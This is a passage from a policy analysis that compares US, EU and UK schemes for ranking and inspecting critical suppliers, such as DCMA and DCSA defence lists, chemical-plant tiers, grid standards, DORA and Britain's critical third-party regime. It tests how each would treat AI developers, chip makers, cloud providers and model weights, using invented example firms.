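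A weakness of the tests is that a small difference can decide the outcome. A product meets the production-time criterion if it takes 12 months to make, but not if it takes 11. If it meets none of the other three criteria, that month determines whether DCMA ever considers the factory. The tests also treat a facility that meets all three task-asset criteria the same as one that barely meets a single criterion, so DCMA still needs a way to rank the facilities within each list. It does so by the harm their loss would do to strategic missions, but has not published the method.

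DCMA's old model rated a company high-risk if it provided no information. Today an analyst has to justify in writing each criterion that a product meets, so a supplier that DCMA knows little about will probably stay off the list. That is a problem for AI, where the important supplier may be three or four contracts removed from anyone DCMA deals with.

Assessors consider threat and vulnerability only after a facility has passed the tests. According to DCMA's *Defense Industrial Base Mission Risk Assessment* (2018), they assess threats and natural hazards for every task critical asset, but only Tier 1 and defense critical assets get a full assessment. The full assessment also covers how vulnerable the facility is, how likely a disruption is and how soon it would affect a mission. Assessors combine these findings with the harm from losing the facility to rate the risk as low, moderate, significant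 or high. This order makes sense because criticality is easier to judge from outside than vulnerability.

However, the threat ratings would do little to separate AI providers. DoD tells assessors to rate the threat as high if intelligence shows that a near-peer adversary is actively targeting an asset, and as significant if the adversary knows the asset's importance or has a history of attacking that type of asset. Going by Feith's list of China's targets, almost every leading provider would start at "significant" or above.

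### Testing three AI providers

The table applies the published criteria to three invented companies. The verdicts are rough judgements, since DCMA's classified procedures might lead to others.

| List | Frontier developer | Maker of advanced chips | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important capabilities | Yes, if the Pentagon relies on its model or needs several suppliers | Yes | Yes, as one of several suppliers the Pentagon needs |
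| Task asset | Yes, while its technology is unique | Yes, for unique technology | Only in exceptional circumstances |
| Task critical asset | Yes, if a mission depends on its model and nobody has certified a substitute | Doubtful, because chips already in use keep working | Possibly, but the Pentagon may treat it as a utility |

The developer's place depends heavily on the criterion for unique technology. "Unique" is a demanding standard when rivals may catch up within months, and DCMA defines neither "unique" nor "essential" in the manual's glossary. An official could read the criterion as covering only the company with the best model at the moment, or every company with some ability that the others lack. The criterion also covers technology still in development, so a developer could qualify through an unreleased model. A lead of a few months could begin and end between full reviews, because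 the Pentagon requires officials to repeat the full identification process only every three years, although they recheck task critical assets annually.

Suppose a military planning system runs on one company's model and a rival's model could probably replace it. Under the rule about untested workarounds, the first developer can still count as task critical until someone certifies the rival's model for that job. The Pentagon could lower the developer's criticality by testing the substitute, which would probably cost far less than protecting the developer against every possible loss.

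The chip maker easily passes the first test because many programmes use its products, few companies can make them, and it can't quickly expand output. It would fit the first task-asset criterion if that did not require a capability unique to defence. A factory that mostly makes chips for commercial data centres doesn't have one, so it would have to qualify through unique technology instead. It may fail at the next stage, because if the factory burned down, the chips already in military computers would keep working and the fire would disrupt purchases planned for later years. The company that came first under the 2007 weights could therefore stop at the second list.

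If the factory is foreign-owned and placed on the third list, American regional commands would have to work with the State Department and the host government to assess it.

Under the locomotive rule, officials can list four of the cloud provider's data centres as one asset if a mission needs them working together. This partly corrects the 2007 model, which treats sites as independent. But DoD advises officials to list commercial assets only if they are unique and stand alone, such as a bridge, port or airfield, and to record commercial power, water and communications as vulnerabilities of whatever they support. This passage of the rules does not mention cloud computing. If officials treat it like communications, they will record the provider as a vulnerability of a dozen military systems without listing it as an asset.

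None of the four lists deals properly with theft. The unique-technology criterion comes closest, because the United States would lose its superiority if a rival copied the technology. But that criterion can only make a facility a task asset, and the later tests are again about what would happen if the facility stopped working. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of critical programmes and technologies to protect from theft and illegal export. GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies* gives elements of AI as an example of what such a list is meant to cover, and reports that some military officials thought earlier efforts were too broad to guide protection. As of November 2024, the Pentagon had no metrics for judging whether the protection measures worked.

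### How DCSA chooses whom to inspect

DCSA inspects for a narrower purpose, to protect classified information the government has given to companies. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) describes a programme with more than 12,500 cleared facilities, meaning sites DCSA has approved for classified work. The programme covers an estimated 90% to 95% of the federal government's classified contracts.

Pentagon rules generally require a security review every 12 months for facilities that hold classified material or have a mitigation agreement to limit foreign influence over them, and every 18 months for other facilities. DCSA can't do all of these reviews, so it has to choose which to do, and it can bring a review forward or postpone it according to risk.

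A tool called Safeguard turns 17 risk indicators into a score for each facility. GAO does not list the indicators or their weights, so readers cannot calculate the score by hand, as they could with DCMA's old model. GAO also does not report whether inspectors find more problems at the facilities with the highest scores.

Headquarters also issues guidance each year on which reviews to speed up or postpone. The main warning signs are a long gap since the last review (more than three years for a facility cleared to the secret level), work on priority technologies that adversaries target, and foreign ownership or influence combined with more than 18 months since a review. Field office chiefs then set the schedule. GAO held 12 focus groups with 80 regional staff, and participants in 10 of them said that critical technologies were a key factor in setting priorities. An AI company with classified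 work would probably be reviewed sooner for this reason.

| Fiscal year | Reviews completed | Industrial security staff | Spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 49 | 400 | 109.4 |
| 2022 | 2,775 | 412 | 103.7 |
| 2023 | 3,618 | 394 | 102.8 |
| 2024 | 4,692 | 403 | 139.0 |
| 2025 | 4,634 | 479 | 163.2 |

The low figures for the first two years reflect the pandemic, when DCSA monitored many companies remotely instead. Part of the extra money since 2023 has gone to a new computer system. The number of reviews rose by 30% in 2024, even though DCSA had one fewer person in the field than the year before. GAO doesn't explain how. Staff may have become more efficient, done shorter reviews or picked simpler facilities, and the totals don't show which.

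### Checking the 25% to 30% estimate

In June 2023 DCSA's director wrote that the agency had the resources to carry out required oversight of only about 25% to 30% of the cleared industrial base. The figure is sound if it refers to every cleared facility, since DCSA was responsible for 12,519 that year and completed 3,618 reviews, or 29%.

But only 9,611 facilities were due for a review that year, and DCSA reviewed about 38% of them, somewhat more than the "around one-third" in one of its later reports. A DCSA staffing study with the same date as the director's memo put coverage at 40%. The director was asking for more staff and so had a reason to prefer the lower figure, but even at 40%, DCSA missed most of its required reviews.

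Coverage has improved since then. The 4,634 reviews in 2025 equal about 37% of all cleared facilities. At that rate, DCSA would take about two years and eight months to visit each facility once, roughly twice as long as the rules generally allow. DCSA officials say they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for each year a review is late. If the effect compounds, as they believe, a facility three years overdue would have about 3 to 16 times as many vulnerabilities. That range is too wide to plan with, but it supports giving weight to the time since the last visit.

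The director's preferred plan would have added 436 field positions to a total workforce of 394. By September 2025 the Pentagon office above DCSA had adopted none of the options, saying the case for them lacked data and a clear link to policy requirements. The office was considering less frequent reviews and a larger role for the armed services. If the Pentagon required a review only every three years, about 4,200 would fall due annually. DCSA already conducts enough reviews to meet that requirement, so its compliance figures would improve without any facility becoming safer.

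DCSA has tried to save effort by having a national centre oversee about 5,000 facilities with no classified material on site. In June 2025 the centre had 11 civilian staff and 47 contractors, and it planned to increase its remote reviews from 100 in 2025 to between 800 and 1,200 in 2026. Participants in all 12 focus groups criticised the centre. Remote reviews are cheaper, but participants in eight groups said that visits were critical for finding violations, and one inspector estimated that 90% of problems are found on site.

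GAO made four recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed with all of them:

- DCSA should give regional staff better tools for analysing risk.
- The office above DCSA should adopt a plan for the staff shortage, which could include less frequent reviews or sharing work with the armed services.
- DCSA should assess the national centre thoroughly, including its staffing and goals.
- DCSA should involve inspectors, the armed services and companies in designing its new computer system.

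The recommendation about the staff shortage matters most, since better analysis can improve the order of the queue but won't shorten it much.

### Which AI providers the programmes reach

The Pentagon's deals give a rough idea of which AI companies come into contact with DCSA. In May 2026 the Pentagon, which now also uses the name War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). SpaceX now includes the developer xAI, according to a 2026 letter from Senator Warren's office (*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*). Anthropic is not among the eight. It had a $200 million Pentagon contract when the Pentagon called it a supply chain risk in February, according to Fortune (2026).

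Companies that handle classified information under these agreements need clearances, which bring them into DCSA's programme but do not open the whole company to inspection. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* promises cleared engineers to help the government, along with cleared safety researchers. A DCSA reviewer would check how those people and their workplaces protect the government's secrets. The weights of a commercial model are normally the company's property and not classified information, so the reviewer might have no reason to ask who can copy them.

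The problems DCSA finds reflect this focus. Of the 1,032 vulnerabilities still open in September 2025, 22% concerned security procedures, 20% training and briefings, and only 11% the security of information systems. A developer could earn DCSA's top rating for a small cleared office without DCSA examining its main training cluster in another state.

Many other important providers have no cleared facility. A factory in Taiwan that makes commercial chips does not need an American clearance, and neither does a company that sells training data to laboratories or a developer whose customers are all civilian. DCMA could still put such a company on its lists, since its tests do not require a clearance. But the task asset list is secret, so DCMA would have the same trouble as in 2007 if it wanted to tell an uncleared company why it needed an inspection.

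A 2019 law requires the Pentagon to improve how it assesses foreign ownership and influence among contractors and subcontractors with contracts above $5 million, including those that do no classified work. DCSA added 42 people at headquarters in 2025, partly for this job. The checks cover who controls a company and would not show whether its model weights are easy to steal. The law also generally exempts commercial products and services, the categories in which most AI companies sell their models, chips and computing time.

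## Chemical plants and the power grid

The Pentagon's programmes mostly reach companies that do business with it. Two other American schemes have covered private sites regardless of who their customers are. From 2007 to 2023 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) placed chemical plants in risk tiers, based mainly on which substances they held and how much. The electricity industry sorts the computer systems that run the grid using fixed thresholds for measures such as a power station's output.

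### Five steps for chemical plants

About 45,000 American facilities made, used or stored hazardous chemicals in 2023, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), DHS narrowed them down in five steps:

1. Screening: DHS listed dangerous chemicals, with a threshold quantity or concentration for each. A facility at or above a threshold had to report its holdings.
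2. Vulnerability assessment: if the report suggested a high risk, the facility assessed its own weaknesses and sent DHS the results.
3. Tiering: DHS put each high-risk facility in one of four tiers and released the others from the programme.
4. Security plan: the owner wrote a plan to meet 18 performance standards, on matters such as fencing, access, staff vetting and cyber security, and DHS reviewed it.
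5. Inspection: DHS was to visit every two years and could order the owner to correct failings.

The standards set goals and let each owner choose how to meet them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND comparison of American security regimes, gives the example of a university building that holds dangerous chemicals, where controlling the doors makes more sense than fencing an open campus.

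DHS scored the dangers of chemical release, theft or diversion, and sabotage slightly differently, according to the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2013). About 90% of the sites were in the programme because their chemicals could be stolen or diverted, according to the Heritage Foundation, a think tank. So CFATS took theft seriously, unlike the Pentagon's schemes, and it is a precedent for giving an AI provider a separate score for each kind of loss.

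The programme started slowly. By November 2013 DHS had approved 348 facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* (2013). That was about a tenth of those it had placed in tiers.

### What GAO found about the tiers

In 2013 GAO found that the method DHS had used to tier about 3,500 sites left out much of the risk. DHS ranked sites mainly by how many people an attack might kill or injure, and ignored economic losses. A plant that was the country's only source of an important chemical could therefore rank low if few people lived nearby, however long it would take to rebuild.

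According to the Heritage Foundation's summary of GAO's findings, plants had to submit vulnerability assessments, but DHS did not use them to assign plants to risk tiers. DHS also did not consider how likely theft or diversion was at the 90% of sites that raised those concerns, and it used outdated threat information for the other 10%.

In 2015, GAO found that DHS had not dealt with errors in some of the data companies reported about their plants and could not be reasonably sure it had identified all the highest-risk sites (Chemical Facility Security News, 2015).

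GAO reported in 2018 that DHS had since commissioned a peer review of the method, changed how it scored threat, vulnerability and consequence, and begun checking the data that plants submitted. GAO closed its 2013 recommendation on the method, marking it as implemented. Even so, GAO wrote in its 2026 report that the programme had identified high-risk sites primarily by the quantity and concentration of their chemicals.

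By February 2018 DHS had assessed 29,195 facilities and rated 3,500 of them, or 12%, as high-risk, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Responders Need More Data on CFATS Facilities* (2018). In 2023 the number of high-risk facilities was about 3,200, which GAO puts at 7% of all chemical facilities. The first percentage is a share of assessed facilities and the second is a share of all chemical facilities, so they don't show that the high-risk share nearly halved.

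DHS had carried out 3,553 compliance inspections by May 2018, about one for each high-risk site, but it could not say how much safer the inspections had made the plants. Its new performance measure compared a plant's security when it first submitted its security plan with its security when DHS approved the plan, which left out improvements from later inspections. DHS had also built an online system to tell local emergency services which chemicals each plant held, but few of those services used it.

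### After the law lapsed

CFATS depended on a temporary law that expired on July 28, 2023. The House had passed a renewal, but senators did not reach an agreement before their summer break, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. CISA, the DHS agency then running the programme, could no longer make plants report their chemicals or follow their security plans, according to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Statutes*. Lawmakers from both parties wanted to restore the programme, and Representative Laurel Lee proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to the trade publication 3E. As of September 2026, Congress had not restored it.

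CISA told GAO that it had not assessed how the lapse affected security. This would be hard to do now because CISA has no way to collect the information needed to identify high-risk sites. GAO tried to analyse the old inspection data but judged them too unreliable because CISA no longer maintains them properly. CISA's active chemical security staff fell from 214 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, and the agency stopped most of its voluntary site assessments.

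Officials and companies told GAO that the worst loss was staff vetting. Only the government can check names against its terrorist watchlist. Under CFATS it vetted about 500,000 people with access to chemical plants and found 13 on the list. CISA spent about $500,000 a year on this for eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match, not counting the plants' own costs. Nobody knows whether any of the 13 planned an attack, or how many people never applied for a job because they expected a check. GAO recommended voluntary vetting, and DHS disagreed. GAO acknowledged that vetting without regulations would raise legal and practical problems, but it kept its recommendation.

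An AI ranking based on a temporary law could fail in the same way, and its data would go out of date sooner. A chemical plant may hold the same substances for decades, while a developer can release several models in a year.

### Fixed thresholds for the grid

For years the grid's reliability rules were voluntary, and some companies did not fully follow them. Congress made the rules mandatory after the 2003 blackout, the largest in the grid's history. NERC, an industry body, now writes the rules, and FERC, the federal energy regulator, approves them. About 1,673 American companies and public bodies must comply.

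Each company rates its own control systems as high, medium or low impact, and must review the ratings at least every 15 months. The rating reflects only a system's criticality to the grid, counting misuse as well as loss. The main thresholds in NERC's *CIP-002-8*, which FERC approved in March 2026 and which takes effect in 2028, are these:

| Rating | Control systems that qualify |
|---|---|
| High | Those at control centres that coordinate reliability across a region; that balance supply and demand for 3,000 megawatts or more of generation; or that run certain medium-impact facilities |
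| Medium | Those at power stations of 1,500 megawatts or more; on transmission lines of 500 kilovolts or more; at substations scoring over 3,000 points; at transmission control centres scoring over 6,000 points; or that can automatically cut off 300 megawatts or more of demand |
| Low | All others that the standard covers |

Each transmission line of 200 to 299 kilovolts adds 700 points to a substation's score, and each line of 300 to 499 kilovolts adds 1,300. A substation with one 230-kilovolt line to each of four other substations scores 2,800 and is rated low impact, unless another rule applies. Adding a 230-kilovolt line to a fifth substation raises the score to 3,500 and the rating to medium.

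The 6,000-point threshold is new; earlier versions of the standard rated every transmission operator's control centre at least medium. NERC ran a field test with 22 organisations above and below the proposed threshold, and none had an effect on the grid serious enough to justify a medium rating, according to FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026). This supports a lower rating for the smaller centres, but it does not show that harm begins at 6,000 points, because the centres above the threshold did not have a serious enough effect either.

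A bigger weakness is that the thresholds apply to each system separately. Ten 400-megawatt power stations can all be low impact, but an attacker who shut them down together would remove 4,000 megawatts from the grid. Most control systems are low impact and face fewer security rules. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) addresses this risk by adding requirements for low-impact systems. Companies must authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic.

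Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, told FERC this was not enough. Haddad argued that if companies must detect intruders but have no duty to respond, the intruders can stay and move on to other systems. FERC replied that companies with low-impact systems already need incident response plans, encouraged NERC to write better guidance on those plans, and approved the standard unchanged. The critics have a point about speed, since a plan can lack a deadline for acting on it.

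### Critical substations and recovery plans

Substations face a separate test under CIP-014, a standard NERC wrote after gunfire knocked out transformers at the Metcalf substation in California in 2013. Transmission owners start with the substations that meet fixed criteria, including the 500-kilovolt and 3,000-point thresholds, then study how losing each one would affect the grid. A substation is critical if its loss could cause instability, uncontrolled separation of parts of the grid or a cascade of failures.

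An independent reviewer verifies the study. For each critical substation, the owner then assesses that site's threats and vulnerabilities and writes a security plan. A third party reviews the assessment and the plan. Owners that found a critical substation last time repeat the study at least every 30 months, and other owners repeat it at least every 60 months.

Another standard, CIP-009, covers recovery plans for high- and medium-impact control systems. A plan must state when to activate it, who does what, and how the company backs up the information it needs to restore the system. Companies must test the plans for high-impact systems, and for medium-impact systems at control centres, at least every 15 months. A tabletop discussion counts as a test. High-impact systems also need an operational exercise every 36 months, in an environment that resembles the real one. Recovery from a real incident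 can replace an exercise. Within 90 days of a test or real recovery, the company must record the lessons and update the plan.

CIP-009 does not require a recovery plan for low-impact systems. It sets no maximum recovery time, so a company can pass an exercise even if its recovery would take too long. A good plan does not lower a system's rating, though it did lower a plant's score in the Pentagon's 2007 model. The grid's approach seems better, because a company cannot escape an inspection by writing a persuasive plan.

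### Thresholds and tailored assessments compared

A fixed threshold is much cheaper to apply than a site-by-site review. FERC estimated that adjusting to the new rating standard would take most companies two hours of paperwork, at a cost of $194 each. It estimated that protecting the systems under the new low-impact rules would cost far more, about $34,000 for each small company. CFATS needed officials to score each site and review its plan, which helps explain why so few plants had approval after six years.

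Thresholds are also more predictable. A utility can work out how a new transmission line would change its rating before building it, while a chemical company could not be sure of its tier until DHS had scored the site. But the wording of a numerical rule can still be disputed. The rule for large power stations covers only control systems that several generating units share and that could affect 1,500 megawatts or more within 15 minutes. NERC, the industry body, had to ask FERC to approve an explanation of "shared" (*Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval of Interpretation*).

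Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it, and whether this does harm depends on what the threshold measures. Suppose a power station has two units of 800 megawatts. A control system that runs both is medium impact, but if the owner gives each unit its own system, neither system can affect 1,500 megawatts and both may be low impact. The owner saves money, and an attacker has to break into two systems. That security benefit disappears if both systems run the same software with the same flaw. Similarly, a chemical plant that cut its stock to get below a CFATS threshold left less for thieves to take, though it might then need more frequent deliveries.

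A threshold based on data centre size could have a worse effect, because a cloud provider could split one large site into several smaller ones that a single mistake could still shut down at once. A better threshold would be based on how much computing capacity a single account or control system can shut down.

CIP-014 combines the two approaches, using thresholds to choose candidates and studies to find which of them are critical. This would suit AI developers, because so few companies train frontier models that auditors could study each company. Mitch and colleagues similarly note that the small number of firms may allow a more tailored approach.

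### What makes a security regime work

Mitch and colleagues compare seven American regimes, which cover chemicals, electricity, nuclear power, health records, payment cards, classified contracts and sensitive defence information. In one place they also list an eighth, FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies. They identify four things a regime needs: leadership with enough authority and staff, clear security requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement.

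The examples of failure are the most useful part. The health department once had 60 investigators for a privacy law that covers more than a million organisations. It relied mainly on self-assessment for years, and when it began proactive audits, it found widespread violations. FedRAMP approved services so slowly that some agencies used uncertified ones. In the payment card industry, some scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

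Industry and government each have drawbacks as rule-writers. NERC's industry-written standards left out some recommended cyber security practices, while DHS went more than a decade without updating its cyber guidance for chemical plants. Mitch and colleagues also found that regulators seldom punish companies and usually give them time to fix problems. They advise regulators to match the demands on a company to its risk and resources, and to consult those affected.

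These lessons are plausible, but the evidence for them is limited. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on security to say which regimes work best. They can show that a regime with few inspectors misses violations, but not how many attacks more inspectors would prevent. A later section covers the three possible regimes they design for AI developers.

### Applying the measures to AI

Most of the physical measures would work at AI data centres and chip factories, but several of them fail for model weights, which the table also covers.

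| Measure | AI data centre | Chip factory | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold by size or quantity | Yes, by power or computing capacity | Yes, by output or share of supply | No, since one copy is enough |
| Fences, guards and locked doors | Yes | Yes | Partly, since thieves can copy weights remotely |
| Staff vetting | Yes | Yes | Yes, for anyone able to copy them |
| Secure remote access and traffic monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
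| Recovery plans and exercises | Yes | Yes, though rebuilding may take years | For deletion or tampering, but not for theft |

The existing rules would still rank many AI sites wrongly. Chip factories use toxic gases such as arsine and phosphine, both on the CFATS list, so a factory could have entered the chemical programme. But its tier would have reflected the danger its gases posed to people, regardless of how much the AI industry depended on its chips.

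The grid standards apply to organisations that generate, transmit, distribute or balance power, whereas a data centre mainly consumes it. During the Virginia fault of July 2026, data centres cut their demand by about 3,800 megawatts at once. For comparison, the standards rate a control centre that balances 3,000 megawatts of generation as high impact. Rating each data centre separately might still have missed the danger, as with the ten small power stations.

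Rules for AI data centres would also have to cover software that moves work between machines. The grid standards largely assumed physical devices behind a security perimeter, according to *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis. NERC asked FERC in July 2024 to approve changes for virtual systems. FERC agreed in March 2026, and the changes take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Nearly four years from request to effect is a long time for the AI industry, where a new model may need a different kind of data centre.

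The chemical programme's approach to theft does not transfer well to model weights because it relies on quantity. A plant can reduce the danger by holding less of a chemical, and it can discover a theft by measuring what is left. A developer that deletes nine of its ten copies has fewer places to guard, but a thief who reaches the last copy still gets the whole model. The developer also cannot discover the theft by checking what is left, because the thief takes a copy and the original stays in place.

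The power grid's recovery rules require companies to back up what they need to restore a system, and an AI developer should likewise back up its weights in case someone deletes or alters them. But each backup is another copy that could be stolen, so an auditor who checks only whether the developer can recover could lead it to make its weights easier to steal.

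## The European Union's list of critical technology suppliers

Financial supervisors in the European Union measure how many customers depend on a supplier, whereas the chemical and grid schemes mostly measure the tonnes a site stores or the megawatts it controls. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, available on EUR-Lex) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. Supervisors use the registers to find suppliers whose failure would disrupt many firms at once, and oversee those suppliers directly.

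DORA has applied since January 2025. The EU gets its data from the suppliers' customers, who must by law keep the registers, so it avoids the problem DCMA had with suppliers ignoring its questionnaires.

Financial firms covered by DORA reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. About 29% of the incidents began with a failure at an outside supplier, which shows that dependence on suppliers is common. But two-thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption, so these figures don't show how much harm a big failure would do.

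### How supervisors choose

Article 31 of DORA sets four criteria:

- Systemic impact: how far a large failure at the provider would disrupt financial services, given the number of firms it serves and their total assets.
- Important customers: how many systemically important banks rely on the provider, and how closely other firms are tied to those banks.
- Critical functions: how far firms rely on the provider, directly or through subcontractors, for their most important work.
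- Substitutability: whether real alternatives exist, and how hard it would be to move data and work to them.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) turns these criteria into a two-step test. The first step is a calculation that covers only services supporting a critical or important function, roughly one whose failure would seriously harm a financial firm or its services. Supervisors calculate the shares separately for each category of firm, such as banks or insurers. The table applies the thresholds to two invented companies in an imaginary EU with 4,000 banks that hold €40 trillion.

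| First-step test | Threshold | Elm, a cloud provider | Cedar, an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of banks served | 10% | 1,200 banks (30%) | 600 banks (15%) |
| Share of bank assets | 10% | €28 trillion (70%) | €16 trillion (40%) |
| Systemically important banks served | One of global importance, three others, or one other with an importance score above 3,000 | Two of global importance | Three others |
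| Other systemic firms served | One clearing house, trading venue, securities depository or trade repository, or three firms of other kinds | One clearing house | One trading venue |
| Banks with no alternative | 10% | 80 banks (2%) | 40 banks (1%) |
| Banks that would find it highly difficult to move | 10% | 800 banks (20%) | 300 banks (7.5%) |
| **Result** | | **Pass** | **Fail** |

A provider must pass the first four tests and at least one of the last two. Cedar fails because too few of its customers would struggle to leave. If another 100 banks said moving would be highly difficult, Cedar would reach 10% and pass.

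The regulation does not define "highly difficult" in months or euros, so the result depends on how banks judge their own situation. A bank may not want to tell its supervisor that it is stuck with a supplier, and a bank that has never tried to switch may misjudge how hard it would be.

Another weakness is that the substitutability tests count firms and ignore their size. Suppose the 20 largest banks held half of all bank assets and none of them could leave Cedar. They would be only 0.5% of the 4,000 banks, so Cedar would fail unless it reached 10% in another category. In a category with only 15 firms, two would be enough to reach 10%.

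Elm moves to the second step, which has no numerical thresholds. Supervisors judge how badly customers would suffer if the service stopped, how critical the service is to customers' work and how much the important customers depend on one another. They also consider whether even a partial alternative exists and whether the provider relies on the same subcontractors as other providers. The grid's rules for critical substations similarly combine thresholds and judgement.

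Supervisors assess a corporate group as a whole, so a cloud provider can't stay off the list by dividing its customers among subsidiaries. That closes the loophole in thresholds based on the size of a single data centre.

Before the final decision, a provider has six weeks to argue against the assessment. A provider left off the list can apply to join it, and the supervisors must answer within six months. DORA exempts some companies, including financial firms that sell technology to other financial firms, and providers that work in only one member state for customers that operate only there.

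### Dependence hidden behind subcontractors

A bank can depend on a company it has no contract with. If it buys an AI service from Cedar, a developer that runs its models on Elm's cloud, the bank also depends on Elm. If it buys access to Cedar's model through Elm, it has a contract with Elm but also depends on Cedar.

Article 31 requires supervisors to count both direct and indirect reliance on a provider, and according to the European Commission, they can also designate a subcontractor in its own right. Counting indirect reliance could decide Cedar's case. Suppose 240 of its 600 banks have contracts with Cedar and the other 360 use its models through cloud providers or software companies. Cedar's share would be 6%, below the first threshold, if supervisors counted only the direct contracts, but 15% if they also counted the indirect customers.

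Finding the indirect customers is the hard part. Once supervisors have designated a provider, they can require it to hand over information about its subcontractors. They can't require this of a small software company that they haven't designated. Suppose a bank buys a fraud-detection program from such a company, and the program uses Cedar's model, which runs on Elm's cloud. Asking Elm for its subcontractors would not reveal Cedar, because Cedar is Elm's customer. The bank would have to learn about Cedar from the software company and record it properly.

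### The first list

The three EU authorities that supervise banks, insurers and securities markets published the list on November 18, 2025. The *List of designated CTPPs* (2025), from the securities authority, ESMA, names 19 providers. They include IBM and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The others are data-centre operators such as Equinix, telecoms companies such as Orange, consultancies such as Accenture, and suppliers of financial data and software such as Bloomberg and SAP.

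The list has no stand-alone AI developer and no specialist chip supplier. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models, but the law directs supervisors mainly to the services that support financial firms' critical functions. Supervisors who inspect Google's cloud business might therefore learn little about how Google protects an unreleased model.

AI developers may be absent from the list for several reasons. Banks may have used AI for few critical functions when they filled in their registers, or thought they could switch models easily. They may also have bought the models through cloud providers already on the list. Banks rarely buy AI chips, and a register of service contracts would probably miss the companies that make them.

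Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic for other companies, is not on the list either. Too few financial firms may have recorded their reliance on it, especially if they used it through another supplier, or enough of them may have thought they could replace it. The list includes no scores that would show why.

The list is alphabetical, so it doesn't show whether Amazon matters more to European finance than Colt, a telecoms company. The lack of a ranking matters less than it did for the Pentagon, because the supervisors must write an annual oversight plan for every designated provider. They also publish the names, whereas DCMA's list was secret.

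The total was still 19 in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. DORA requires the supervisors to update the list every year.

### What inspectors can do

The European Banking Authority leads the oversight of all 19 providers, according to PwC Legal's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026). DORA gives the lead to the authority whose firms hold the most assets among a provider's customers, which favours the banking authority because banks hold large assets. The authorities drew up oversight plans for 2026, set up joint examination teams by the end of 2025 and prepared to charge the providers fees.

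The EU authorities that oversee these suppliers do not appear to have published findings from any inspection. DORA requires them to send recommendations to the supplier and its customers' supervisors within three months of an inspection, but does not require them to make the recommendations public. They must normally publish any fines.

Inspectors can enter offices and data centres, seal records, copy documents and summon company representatives to explain the records and documents. They examine physical security, recovery plans, security testing and how easily customers can take their data elsewhere. They also check whether the provider keeps data confidential and unaltered, so the inspections cover more kinds of loss than the ranking does.

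A provider that withholds information or refuses an inspection can be fined up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover each day, for at most six months. The maximum total is therefore about 0.5% of annual turnover, so a company with €100 billion in annual sales could be fined about €2.7 million a day and €500 million in total. These fines do not apply to a provider that cooperates with the inspection and then ignores a recommendation. A stronger threat is that national supervisors may order financial firms to end their contracts with a provider that blocks an inspection.

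Inspectors' powers are weaker outside the EU. They can visit a data centre in Virginia, for example, only if the provider consents and the American authorities do not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, January 2026) reported doubts about how much control European regulators would have over cloud providers. DORA partly addresses this by barring financial firms from using a designated foreign provider unless it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. But a subsidiary in Dublin might not run the software or employ the administrators that inspectors most need to see. If inspectors can't go to the main site, they must rely on the documents they have and record what they could not check.

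### Britain's regime for critical third parties

The United Kingdom relies on judgement rather than thresholds like the EU's. Under HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), the Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Officials must consider how important the services are to essential activities and the number and type of firms that use them, but they do not have to find that a fixed share of firms, such as 10% of banks, uses the supplier.

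Regulators normally recommend that the Treasury designate a company. The Treasury then allows about three months for the company to make its case and another three for a decision. The regulators can later recommend removing the designation. The Treasury designates a whole legal entity, but the regulators oversee only the services that matter to the financial system.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud and other providers could threaten financial stability. The UK's rules for such providers did not come into force until January 2025, and the first four designations took effect on July 13, 2026. The government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, names subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle.

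On November 17, 2026, the Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 as critical third parties, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock's software helps financial institutions manage investments, and Form3's helps banks make payments. Five of the nine (the four cloud providers and Bloomberg) also have businesses on the EU list.

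Designated companies must run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*. Banks remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers, including those on the list.

No stand-alone AI developer is on the British list either. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the government to designate the AI and cloud providers most critical to finance. After the first round of designations, the committee said specific AI firms might need to be designated as finance used more AI, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

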